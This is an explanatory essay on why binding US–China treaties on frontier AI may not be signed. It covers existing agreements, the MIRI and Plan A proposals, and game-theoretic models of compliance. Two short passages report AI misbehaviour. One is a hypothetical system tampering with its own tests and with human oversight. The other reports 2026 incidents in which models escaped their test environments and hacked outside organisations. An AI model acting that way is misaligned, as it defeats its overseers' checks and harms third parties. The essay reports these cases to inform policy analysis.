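# Why international treaties on advanced AI may not be signed, and how to choose safety work if they are not

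## What a treaty on advanced AI is, and what governments have signed by December 2026

A treaty on advanced AI would be a written agreement, binding under international law, in which states limit how they and their companies build the most powerful AI systems. Researchers have drafted several versions, and in September 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American AI companies, asked the US and Chinese governments to coordinate a slower pace of development. No government has signed such a treaty. Governments have instead created one convention on AI and human rights, a series of summit declarations, some United Nations bodies that study and discuss AI, and a few modest arrangements between the United States and China from autumn 2026.

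Frontier AI means the most capable general AI models at a given time. Private companies build most of them, and Chatham House, a London institute for international affairs, finds that these companies are overwhelmingly in the United States and China. An agreement that left out either country would therefore fail to cover many frontier models.

Superintelligence is AI that outperforms the best human experts at almost every intellectual task. However, President Donald Trump has made "super intelligence", or SI, the US government's name for AI of every kind. Trump thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). A US–China "super intelligence dialogue" is therefore about AI in general, and its name is not evidence that the two governments share a view about superintelligence.

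Misalignment is an AI system pursuing aims its developers did not intend. A small example is a system that learns to tamper with its own tests because tampering earns a higher score. The larger worry is that a far more capable system could tamper with human oversight in the same way. Compute is the processing power that trains and runs AI, measured in chips or in arithmetic operations (FLOP). Because chips are physical objects made in a small number of factories, compute is an attractive basis for limits on AI. European Union law already uses a compute threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

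### Treaty, political understanding, company pledge

Governments commit themselves in several forms, and the form decides what the other side can do if they change their minds.

A treaty is an agreement that binds states under international law. A government that signs one endorses the text, and its only duty at that stage is not to defeat the treaty's purpose while it decides whether to join. The state formally consents to be bound by ratifying the treaty, usually after its legislature has approved. In the United States, two-thirds of the senators voting must agree, although presidents can also conclude binding executive agreements without that vote. In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides. The treaty then enters into force once the conditions in its text are met, commonly a minimum number of ratifications.

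A treaty that has been signed may never enter into force. The United States and China both signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on 24 September 1996, the day it opened for signature. Neither has ratified it, and it is still not in force.

A political understanding is a commitment between governments that has no legal force, such as a summit statement or an agreed channel for emergencies. A government that breaks one damages trust and its own reputation, but the other side has no legal claim against it. In a company pledge, a developer promises the public or a government that it will test its models or hold back a dangerous one, and it can usually rewrite the promise. A pledge is even weaker as a tool between states because it doesn't oblige any state to do anything for another.

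People want the strongest of these forms for AI for two reasons. First, harm from a misaligned or misused frontier system would not stop at the border of the country that built it. Analysts interviewed for ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) said that an extinction event would devastate both China and the United States, and that AI-fuelled terrorism could endanger both. Second, whoever slows down alone may be overtaken. When Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, announced a precautionary slowdown in September 2026, he also warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. A treaty would let each side slow down on condition that the other does too. The same two reasons also explain why a treaty is difficult. The political scientist Sarah Kreps told ABC News that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe, but both have also declared AI valuable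 for competing with each other.

### The Council of Europe convention

One treaty on AI exists. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, adopted its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law in May 2024 and opened it for signature in Vilnius that September. The United States, the United Kingdom, Israel and the European Union signed on the first day. Canada, Japan, Switzerland and Ukraine followed in 2025. China took no part in the drafting. The convention enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it.

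Parties commit to keeping AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout a system's life. They must have rules on transparency, accountability, non-discrimination and privacy, a remedy for people whose rights an AI system has violated, and a procedure for assessing risks before and during use. Each party must also consider whether certain uses call for a moratorium or a ban. This is the closest the convention comes to setting a limit, and each state decides for itself whether to impose one.

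The convention's exemptions matter more here than its duties. It does not cover national defence, and a party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests. It covers research and development only once someone makes the system available for use, or if testing could interfere with people's rights. For private companies that are not acting for a public authority, a state may either apply the convention's principles or choose other appropriate measures.

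A company's training run for a model far more capable than any before it would count largely as research under the convention, or as defence if a defence ministry ordered it. The convention sets no limit on compute or capability and provides for no inspectors. The number of ratifications therefore matters little for frontier AI, because the race would continue as before even if every state ratified.

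### The AI summits, from Bletchley to New Delhi

The summits dealt more directly with frontier risk, but their declarations had no legal force. In November 2023 the British government gathered 28 countries and the European Union at Bletchley Park. All of them, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, whether deliberately or by accident. It remains one of the few texts in which both countries acknowledge that danger. The signatories agreed to cooperate on research and on understanding the risks, but the declaration set no limits.

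At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 27 countries and the European Union signed a ministerial statement. China did not sign it, although a Chinese developer, Zhipu AI, was among 16 companies that made a pledge there. The companies promised to publish the thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. On paper, this went further than anything the governments had accepted for themselves, but each company wrote its own thresholds.

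At the Paris summit in February 2025, around 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and the United Kingdom declined. The British government said the statement offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did too little to address national security. US Vice President JD Vance used the summit to warn against excessive regulation. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, more than 80 countries, including both the United States and China, endorsed a voluntary closing declaration that was mostly about spreading AI's benefits.

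The two countries have both endorsed two summit texts, the first on catastrophic risk and the second on benefits. Neither text obliged them to do anything in particular about frontier models. We can infer less from the refusals than it seems, because a government gives up little by signing a declaration or by refusing to.

### The United Nations and the talks on autonomous weapons

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two AI bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and summarise the evidence each year without prescribing policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together to talk, with sessions set for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Both cover only non-military AI. The United States voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026.

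Neither body can bind a state. Chatham House calls them considerable efforts but concludes that no international institution has yet made substantial progress on governing AI. It also warns that the UN's habit of deciding by consensus pulls any text towards the lowest common denominator. The Security Council can bind every member, but the United States and China each hold a veto there. It heard from AI scientists and company heads on 23 September 2026. The day before, Trump had told the General Assembly that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*).

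In July 2026 China launched its own forum, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with 29 countries and, as Roytburg notes, no major Western democracy. It promises developing countries access to AI, so that a few American companies do not dominate. This aim differs from restraint and sometimes conflicts with it. At the Security Council, for example, Pakistan, a founding member, warned against safety measures that become a way of denying technology to others.

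States have been trying to write binding rules for AI in weapons for longer than for any other use of AI. The United States, China and Russia are all parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its parties first discussed autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action, in 2014. A formal group of governmental experts has met since 2017 and produced eleven non-binding guiding principles in 2019. Its latest mandate, set in 2023 and lasting until the convention's review conference in November 2026, was to formulate "elements of an instrument" by consensus. The mandate left open whether the instrument would be a treaty. Even if the group had fully succeeded, governments would still have had to negotiate a treaty before they could sign one.

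The consensus rule and the difficulty of defining the weapons held the group back. Under consensus, any one party can block a text that nearly everyone wants. In December 2024, the General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further talks, with Russia among the three against. China has said it supports a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but its definition covers only systems that no human can stop once they start and that also learn and expand their abilities on their own. Almost no weapon an army would buy fits that definition. The United States preferred a voluntary declaration on responsible military use, which it issued in 2023 and which China did not endorse. Negotiators of a frontier AI treaty would have a harder problem, because they would have to define a dangerous level of general capability, which is less concrete than an autonomous weapon.

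### The United States and China in 2026

The United States and China had few official exchanges on AI before 2026. Their officials met once for talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. That November, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House included this in its written account of the meeting. Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing, as Stan (2026) reported in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. In *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum from Stanford University's DigiChina, specialists were unsure how promising the newly announced channels for consultation were.

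The American tone hardened over the summer. In June, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who later handled the AI talks with China, called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026) reported that in the second week of September he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the race. These spoken remarks committed nobody, but they show how the government's chief negotiator ranked the dangers.

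On 14 September both capitals reacted to the American executives' calls for a slowdown. Trump posted on social media that the only guardrail the country needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that whoever wins AI wins (Forlini, 2026, *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*). At a press briefing in Beijing, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. In Xinhua's report, *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026), he neither accepted nor expressly rejected a limit on frontier models. Most coverage took his answer as a refusal, which is probably right as a forecast of Chinese policy. Neither government's statement is a commitment to the other.

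Within days, on 16 September, the United States said it was open to discussing AI's "shared risks" with China (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*). On 20 September, in Manhattan, Bessent proposed to Chinese officials that each country alert the other to AI incidents that threaten national security. Chip export controls, which Beijing most wants loosened, were not up for negotiation, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. China's commerce ministry then described the meeting as the two countries' first dialogue on AI, although they had already held one in Geneva.

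The Washington summit of 24 and 25 September produced the fullest written record of the year. On the morning of the 24th, Trump posted about AI that "I want to leave it exactly where it is" and claimed that China's position was the same. China's written account of that day's talks does not support his claim about its position. According to the foreign ministry's account, quoted in *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026), Xi proposed that the two sides continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI, which "must be kept under human control". The ministry also recorded Trump as favouring more cooperation on AI, but this is China's paraphrase of his remarks, and the White House had published no account of its own by the next morning.

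Late on 25 September it published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). According to its AI passage, which The Korea Times reproduced, the two countries established a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI", would hold the next exchange by November, and agreed to establish "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China's foreign ministry issued a statement on the 26th that matches on all three points, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The ministry added that the two sides had agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, but that agreement is not itself a signature, and the memorandum is not specifically about AI.

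Because the two governments issued matching statements, the dialogue and the channel are the firmest agreements they have on AI, but they are political understandings with little detail. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) observed that nobody had made clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. A government could therefore keep an embarrassing incident to itself and argue that it had broken no promise. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, also wanted to limit the dialogue, writing that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes his post and adds that Washington had asked the G20 group of large economies not to govern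 AI either.

Bessent gave more detail over the following weeks, but only in speech. *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (International Business Times, 2026) reported that in early October he criticised AI "alarmism" but conceded that more cooperation with China was desirable. In prepared remarks in New York in the second week of November, he said the dialogue would let the two governments compare how they test advanced models before release, and that each could expect an alert from the other after a serious incident. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026) noted that he made no commitment to limit the technology's advance. Trump had told CBS a few days earlier, "I don't mind guardrails", provided that regulation did not leave the United States in second place behind China. This is a real change of tone from the post of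 14 September, but almost any limit on American developers would struggle to meet that condition.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour, three days after the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips. They agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), and Trump said they had discussed superintelligence, but did not define it. The next day, Bessent said in a television interview that the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

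Bessent described that agreement in three ways in the same CNBC interview. He said first that it covered "any" military decision, then that it ruled out autonomy for "major military actions", and later that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. The first version would cover a drone choosing a single target, while the last might be satisfied by one general approving a campaign that machines then carry out. "Involved" is also weaker than "in control". A written text would settle which version was meant, but the report that AsiaOne carried mentions no document. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how the agreement would work in practice. Bessent's spoken account carries less weight than the Lima sentence on nuclear weapons from two years earlier, which the White House wrote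 down.

Trump and Xi expect to meet once more in 2026, at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. AsiaOne lists tariffs as the unfinished business. The dialogue and the incident channel cover what the two governments tell each other, and the Shenzhen understanding covers the use of AI in war. As of early December 2026, no binding agreement between the United States and China limits the development of frontier AI.

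## Decide which agreement is in question

The United States signed a treaty on AI, the Council of Europe convention, in 2024. Neither the United States nor China has offered to join a worldwide halt to the training of more capable models, which would be a very different agreement. A forecast that puts "a treaty" at 5% or at 60% therefore means little until the forecaster states what the treaty would forbid and which countries would have to join.

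### A scale of agreements

Most proposals fall roughly into five kinds, which the table lists from weak terms to strong ones. The strength of the terms is separate from their legal force. Two governments could bind themselves under international law only to report accidents to each other, or they could informally agree to halt all large training runs.

| Agreement | What it forbids | Who must join | What inspectors need to see | What each side gives up |
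|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notification | Hiding a serious AI incident from the other side | The two rivals are enough | Almost nothing | Some secrecy about its own failures |
| Ban on one use, such as designing biological weapons | That use, but not the models capable of it | Ideally every state | Laboratories, and how people use the models | Little, if it never intended the use |
| Common testing rules | Releasing a model that fails agreed tests | Every state with frontier developers | Test methods and results, sometimes the models | Some trade secrets and control over release dates |
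| Limit on the speed of development | Raising capability faster than the agreed rate | The United States, China and the main chip-making states | Large data centres, chip production, training runs | The chance to pull ahead |
| Halt | Training and research that lead to more capable general models | Eventually every state that could build them | All of that, plus small chip clusters and researchers' work | The benefits of better models, and any lead, perhaps for decades |

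Incident notification is the closest to existing practice. The channel that the United States and China announced in September 2026 would need a binding text and a definition of an incident to become a treaty of this kind. Governments can agree on notification treaties quickly. They adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents five months after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster.

A ban on designing biological weapons with AI would add little to either country's obligations, because both already belong to the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the weapons however someone designs them. The new ban would matter mainly if it also required governments to stop private users from getting a model's help with designing these weapons. Common testing rules would go further than the comparison of test methods that Bessent described in November, because a developer would have to withhold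 a model that failed the tests.

None of these would stop either country from building more capable models as fast as it can. A limit on the pace of development would, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked for something of this kind in September. Each government would then want to know where the other's chips are and what they are used for, so the last two rows require much more demanding inspection.

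More countries also have to join. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused and nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

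An appendix to the same work sketches how governments might move up the scale. They would start with a joint declaration and a promise not to be first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids or hospitals. Hotlines would follow, then yearly confidential disclosures about the most consequential systems and advance notice of large training runs. Binding limits would come only after these steps. The US–China arrangements of autumn 2026 resemble the early stages. But Scher and colleagues call the sequence hypothetical, and governments can stop at any stage, so a signed notification agreement would be weak evidence that a halt would follow.

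### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit whose leaders expect that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Their draft, from November 2025, is the most detailed text for a halt. It bans superintelligence, which it defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can measure that in a model before training it, so the working limits are on training compute:

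- Above 10^24 operations, nobody may train a new model.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only methods on an approved list.
- Below 10^22, anyone may train without asking.
- Models that exist when the agreement takes effect may keep running, but nobody may train them further with more than 10^23 operations.

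The upper limit is a tenth of the threshold in European Union law. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about three times the limit for its V3 model, and between 50 and 100 models had exceeded it by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues set the limit low on purpose because nobody knows at what scale the danger begins.

The compute limits depend on knowing where the chips are. Any cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Each country would have 120 days to find, register and gather its clusters, and would update the register at least every 90 days. Owners would keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are.

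The number 16 follows from the training limits. At half their top speed in low-precision arithmetic, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. They reach 10^22 operations in a week and 10^24 in two years. Someone with a legal, undeclared cluster could therefore run small experiments freely, but a forbidden training run would be very slow.

Better algorithms would make a limit on compute less effective over time. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and the same 16 chips could train it in a week. The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient general training methods, training spread across many sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. Governments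 would have to penalise people who did prohibited work, and nobody could fund, teach or publish it. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but argue that a limit on compute alone would eventually fail.

At first, only the United States and China would sit on the Executive Council that runs the agreement. The council would decide by consensus, and each member could veto the technical body that does the daily work. Inspections of a suspected secret site would also need consensus, so either country could block an inspection of itself. Other states that joined could advise the council, but they would have no vote unless it admitted them.

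States that stay outside the treaty would get no AI chips and no equipment to make them. If credible evidence showed that any state, member or not, was working towards superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb its data centres. Members would promise not to treat such an attack as aggression, but a treaty cannot bind a state that has not joined it, so the promise would not restrain an outsider who had been attacked, or its allies. A member that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters, and it could still be attacked afterwards.

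The draft's approach to existing models is out of date. Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that running these models was safe enough to allow, but warned that this would change once AI could do much of the work of AI research. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Lawfare's podcast in August 2026 that this had begun, with models writing huge amounts of code at Anthropic and OpenAI, although the companies had not fully automated their research. Negotiators using the draft now would have to decide which existing models may keep running and for what purposes, a question the draft mostly leaves aside.

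### Plan A

*AI 2040: Plan A* (2026) proposes a speed limit. Published in July by the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit Kokotajlo runs, it is a year-by-year story in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. It is meant as a recommendation, not a forecast, and assumes that the American government chooses well. Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* (2026) that a good recommendation is worth making even to an audience that is "probably not going to listen".

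In the story, both countries declare their chips and pause new training while they negotiate. Companies then resume training in data centres that both governments can monitor, under a ceiling on capability that the two countries raise together. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, explains that development then pauses in the mid-2030s, once AI is about as able as the best human experts. For the rest of the decade, vast numbers of these systems, closely guarded, work on preventing misalignment. If they have not solved it by 2040, the pause can continue.

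The central rule is "total research transparency". The clearest definition comes from a staff member of METR, an organisation that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, in Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* (2026). Roughly, everyone can see whatever a company's own researchers can see, and anyone can run whatever experiments those researchers can run. Customers' data stays private. So do the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief could use them to start a secret project. Under this rule, outsiders could notice a dangerous practice without having to guess in advance what to ask the company. The METR employee acknowledges that companies would lose most of their valuable secrets and that the United States would lose a large part of its lead over China.

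Plan A has no world regulator. Each country regulates its own companies, sees what the others are doing and objects if it is alarmed. The plan gives an example set in 2031, in which a Chinese company finds a way for models to keep learning after release. Chinese regulators think it is fine, but American ones want it banned. The US president telephones Xi, they bargain and threaten, and eventually both countries ban it. Other states mostly watch, in return for access to the systems and a share of the wealth.

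In the deal described in *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a* (2026), China and America would each put their new data centres where the other could seize them, to discourage either from walking out. China's would be in Canada and America's in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, each country would be expected to destroy its own chips before the other took them.

Plan A lets AI development continue, on the view that any such deal is unlikely to last and that it is better to use a decade well than to count on fifty years. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in 2026. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo still puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% if governments carry out the plan.

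In that interview Kokotajlo also said that Plan A would look more like the Second World War, when American and Soviet staff were in constant contact about who would do what, than like two governments signing a big treaty and going home. Much of Plan A could come about through political understandings and parallel national laws, so a forecast of "no treaty" could be correct even in a world that had slowed AI down.

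### The case against signing

Keegan McBride of the Oxford Internet Institute and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, make the fullest objection to binding limits in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* (2025). They argue that research has shown the dangers to be overstated, and in particular that AI is unlikely to create new biological, chemical or nuclear threats. They also doubt that illiberal states would join, and argue that nations cheat on such commitments when their security or prosperity is threatened. Both proposals try to deal with cheating through inspection.

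The evidence about danger that McBride and Thierer had in January 2025 came from much weaker models. In July 2026, as Lawfare's host recalled, systems from Anthropic and OpenAI got out of their test environments and hacked outside organisations, which their developers had not intended. These incidents fell far short of extinction, but the sceptics' evidence could not have covered failures of this kind. Scher and colleagues argue instead that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt. They cite a survey in which 38% of researchers at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task. The survey dates from 2023 and measures only opinion, but to reject their conclusion, a sceptic would still have to put the risk far below 10% or show that a treaty would not reduce it.

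The objection also applies to fewer kinds of agreement than the paper's title suggests. McBride and Thierer call dialogue between countries on AI safety "wise" but oppose formally binding constraints on American AI. Most of their argument is about limits on what American companies may build, and little of it applies to a duty to report incidents.

A treaty would also delay benefits, from medical advances to economic growth. Scher and colleagues accept this as a drawback of their halt, though people could keep using existing models and some uses, such as self-driving cars, would be exempt. Alexander denies that Plan A has the same problem, since in its scenario the economy roughly doubles every year and only 8% of Americans still have paid work by 2036–37. Those figures come from the plan's own economic model, so they reflect its authors' beliefs and are not independent evidence for them.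 Alexander concedes that if the alternative to Plan A is merely a few impressive inventions in the 2040s, then "I'm wrong about everything". His reply therefore persuades only people who already expect superintelligence soon.

The objection about power is harder to answer. A critique titled *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026) points out that Plan A would give governments physical access to almost everything people do with AI, in readable form. At most 100,000 H100s' worth of computing worldwide, a small fraction of what the plan expects to exist, would come with full guarantees that nobody stores a conversation. The plan has an elaborate mechanism to stop governments from leaving the deal but none to make them respect privacy. Kokotajlo replied below the critique that surveillance would be worse without the plan, because fewer companies and countries would control frontier AI, and that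 the plan could work with far more private computing. Scher and colleagues similarly argue that the present race could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. Both replies compare a treaty with a race that ends in superintelligence. For anyone who doubts the race would end that way, the surveillance is a definite harm accepted for a speculative benefit, and the plan's defenders have offered no safeguard that a determined government could not drop.

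Limits could also protect the leading companies from competition. Under MIRI's draft, owners of models trained with more than 10^24 operations could keep selling them, while newcomers could not train equally capable ones. Their advantage would be smaller than this suggests, because they could not improve their models much either and many existing models are free to download. Plan A would instead require the leading companies to publish their methods so that others can catch up, and it predicts strong opposition from them for that reason.

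### Whether anyone can say what a treaty would contain

McBride and Thierer complain that proposals for AI agreements consist of lofty principles. They ask who would decide what "safe" means, and argue that nuclear treaties had a clear goal. Their complaint about principles fairly describes many texts that governments have signed, but not MIRI's draft, which appeared ten months later with 15 articles, numerical limits, deadlines and a procedure for leaving. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement pointed to two other proposals: *A Narrow Path*, from the campaign group ControlAI, and an initiative named after the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy.

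Both drafts have gaps. MIRI's leaves the exact definition of an AI chip, and many of the monitoring methods, to annexes that nobody has written. That is less damaging than it sounds, since the Non-Proliferation Treaty also left the details of nuclear inspections to later agreements with each country. Plan A's gap is more serious. The critique calls the plan "half of a deal" because it details how each country could destroy the other's computing power but gives no procedure for settling a dispute before then. A government would want to know that procedure before putting much of its economy at a rival's mercy. Kokotajlo answered that the authors had debated how much structure to impose, that they would welcome a better design, and that bargaining in the open would still be better than the present situation. That may be true, but it gives a cautious government little reason to sign. MIRI's draft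 partly addresses this by keeping an existing limit in place if the two countries disagree about changing it.

People can say what a treaty would contain, but they disagree, and the two best-developed proposals are incompatible on some points. MIRI's draft would limit the number of chips, while under Plan A, many more data centres would be built. The sharpest conflict is over research. If a company discovered a much cheaper way to train general models, Plan A would require it to make the method public, while MIRI's draft would make publishing it an offence.

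## Test whether rival governments would gain by keeping it

No court could force the United States or China to keep a treaty on AI, so each would keep it only while that served its interests better than cheating. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, distinguishes two situations that look alike from outside. In one, rival governments need only reassure each other that they will comply. In the other, each would cheat even if it knew the other would comply.

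### Two games that differ by one number

Suppose two governments each decide, round after round, whether to restrain their AI development or to race. A round might last a year. The payoffs below are illustrative and combine everything a government cares about, including security, wealth and the risk of catastrophe.

| This government | Its rival | Payoff in a trust dilemma | Payoff in a prisoner's dilemma |
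|---|---|---|---|
| Restrains | Restrains | 10 | 10 |
| Restrains | Races | 0 | 0 |
| Races | Restrains | 7 | 12 |
| Races | Races | 4 | 4 |

In the trust dilemma, which some writers call a stag hunt or a coordination game, a government that cheats an honest rival gets 7 instead of 10, so it would race only out of fear that the rival will race. Let p be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back then earns 10p on average, and racing earns 7p + 4(1 − p), or 4 + 3p. Holding back is better once p exceeds 4/7, about 57%. A government that puts p at 50% will race, because it expects 5.5 from racing and 5 from holding back, although it would much prefer that neither government raced. Hotlines and inspections can lead such a pair to hold back, because the two governments lack only confidence in each other.

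In the prisoner's dilemma, if p is the probability that the rival keeps the treaty, racing earns an average of 12p + 4(1 − p), or 4 + 8p. Keeping the treaty earns 10p, which is less for every possible p, so racing is always better in a single round. Even perfect proof that the rival will keep the treaty would not change this, because racing would still earn 12 rather than 10. Both governments therefore race and get 4 each, although they would get 10 each if both kept the treaty.

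### What changes when the game repeats

Governments in a prisoner's dilemma can still cooperate if they expect to face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose both hold back until one detects the other cheating, and then both race for ever. A cheater gets 12 a round until its rival finds out and 4 a round afterwards. Let q be the chance of detection in each round, and let δ, the discount factor, be the weight a government gives to the next round compared with this one. If δ is 0.9, a payoff of 10 next round counts as 9 now.

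Permanent restraint is worth 10/(1 − δ). The value of cheating, V, is 12 now plus the discounted future, in which the rival either detects the cheating or doesn't:

V = 12 + δ[4q/(1 − δ) + (1 − q)V]

Restraint is at least as good as cheating when 10/(1 − δ) ≥ V, which simplifies to:

δ(1 + 3q) ≥ 1

The 3 compares the 6 points a round that a cheater loses after detection with the 2 points a round that it gains before.

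With δ = 0.9, the pact holds if q is at least about 0.04, even though a cheater could then expect to go undetected for some 27 rounds. With δ = 0.5, q must be at least about 0.33. Below δ = 0.25, even certain detection would not deter cheating. At δ = 0.2, for example, permanent restraint is worth 12.5, while a cheater whose rival always finds out after one round still gets 13. A bigger gain from cheating also raises the q required. If cheating yielded 20 a round instead of 12, q would have to be about 0.19 to restrain a government with δ = 0.9, and no inspection could restrain one with δ = 0.5. The formula assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm, which would end a pact that both sides were keeping.

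A government's δ can be low even if its leaders are patient, because it must also discount the future by the chance that there will be no next round. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that somebody will win the AI race decisively this year, next year's payoffs count for at most 20% of their value. The threat of punishment no longer deters that government, because a decisively beaten rival could not punish it.

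In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) built this feature into a model for RAND, an American policy research organisation. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can replace human thinking on most economic and military tasks. Two countries each develop it at a normal or an accelerated pace. The first to succeed receives a payoff of A and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both suffer a harm c. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates has a probability x of being first, where x is below 0.5. In a single round, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, and a trust dilemma if it is smaller. With A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3, the left side is 16, so they face a prisoner's dilemma if they expect acceleration to do each of them less than 16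 points of harm, and a trust dilemma if they expect more.

In the repeated version, AGI may arrive in any round and ends the game when it does. Suppose the harm is 10, which leaves a net temptation of 6. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, restraint survives as long as it yields about 0.7 points a round more than accelerating alone. At 50% it must yield 6 more, and at 80% it must yield 24 more, so an imminent breakthrough makes a pact harder to sustain when governments want AGI more than they fear it. If the harm is 20, the net temptation is negative, and a higher chance of early arrival strengthens the pact by making restraint more attractive.

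The temptation to defect also depends on a treaty's terms. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes comparing agreements by how much the first country to defect would improve its chance of winning the race. Incident notification does well on this test because hiding an accident would not help a country win. Under MIRI's draft halt, a defector with secret clusters of 16 chips would start very slowly. Under Plan A, which keeps huge data centres running, a defector could start fast unless its rival seized the data centres first.

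### Bargaining and commitment

So far the two governments have had only one deal to accept or reject. Fearon (1998) points out in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that states must first agree on terms, and only then face the repeated prisoner's dilemma of keeping them. When states expect to deal with each other for a long time, an agreement is easier to enforce, because a cheater has more to lose. But each side also holds out for better terms, because it will have to live with them for longer. The American and Soviet governments were slow to agree on limiting their arsenals, even though they expected to be rivals for decades, which ought to have made restraint easy to sustain.

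The terms of an AI treaty would divide the United States and China in this way. A fixed ceiling on capability would let the country behind catch up, while the same limit on both countries' rate of progress would preserve the gap. Either might be safer for both than a race, but each government could delay for years while holding out for the version it prefers. The choice of terms would matter less in a short agreement, but a government has less reason to keep an agreement that is about to expire.

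Fearon described a second obstacle in a 1995 article on why rational states go to war. A state that expects to become much stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its strength later. Suppose two equal rivals agree to divide some benefit evenly, but one will soon be strong enough to demand nine-tenths. The other can foresee the demand, so it may prefer to fight now. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Goodwill today doesn't solve it, because the promise has to bind a future government with different options.

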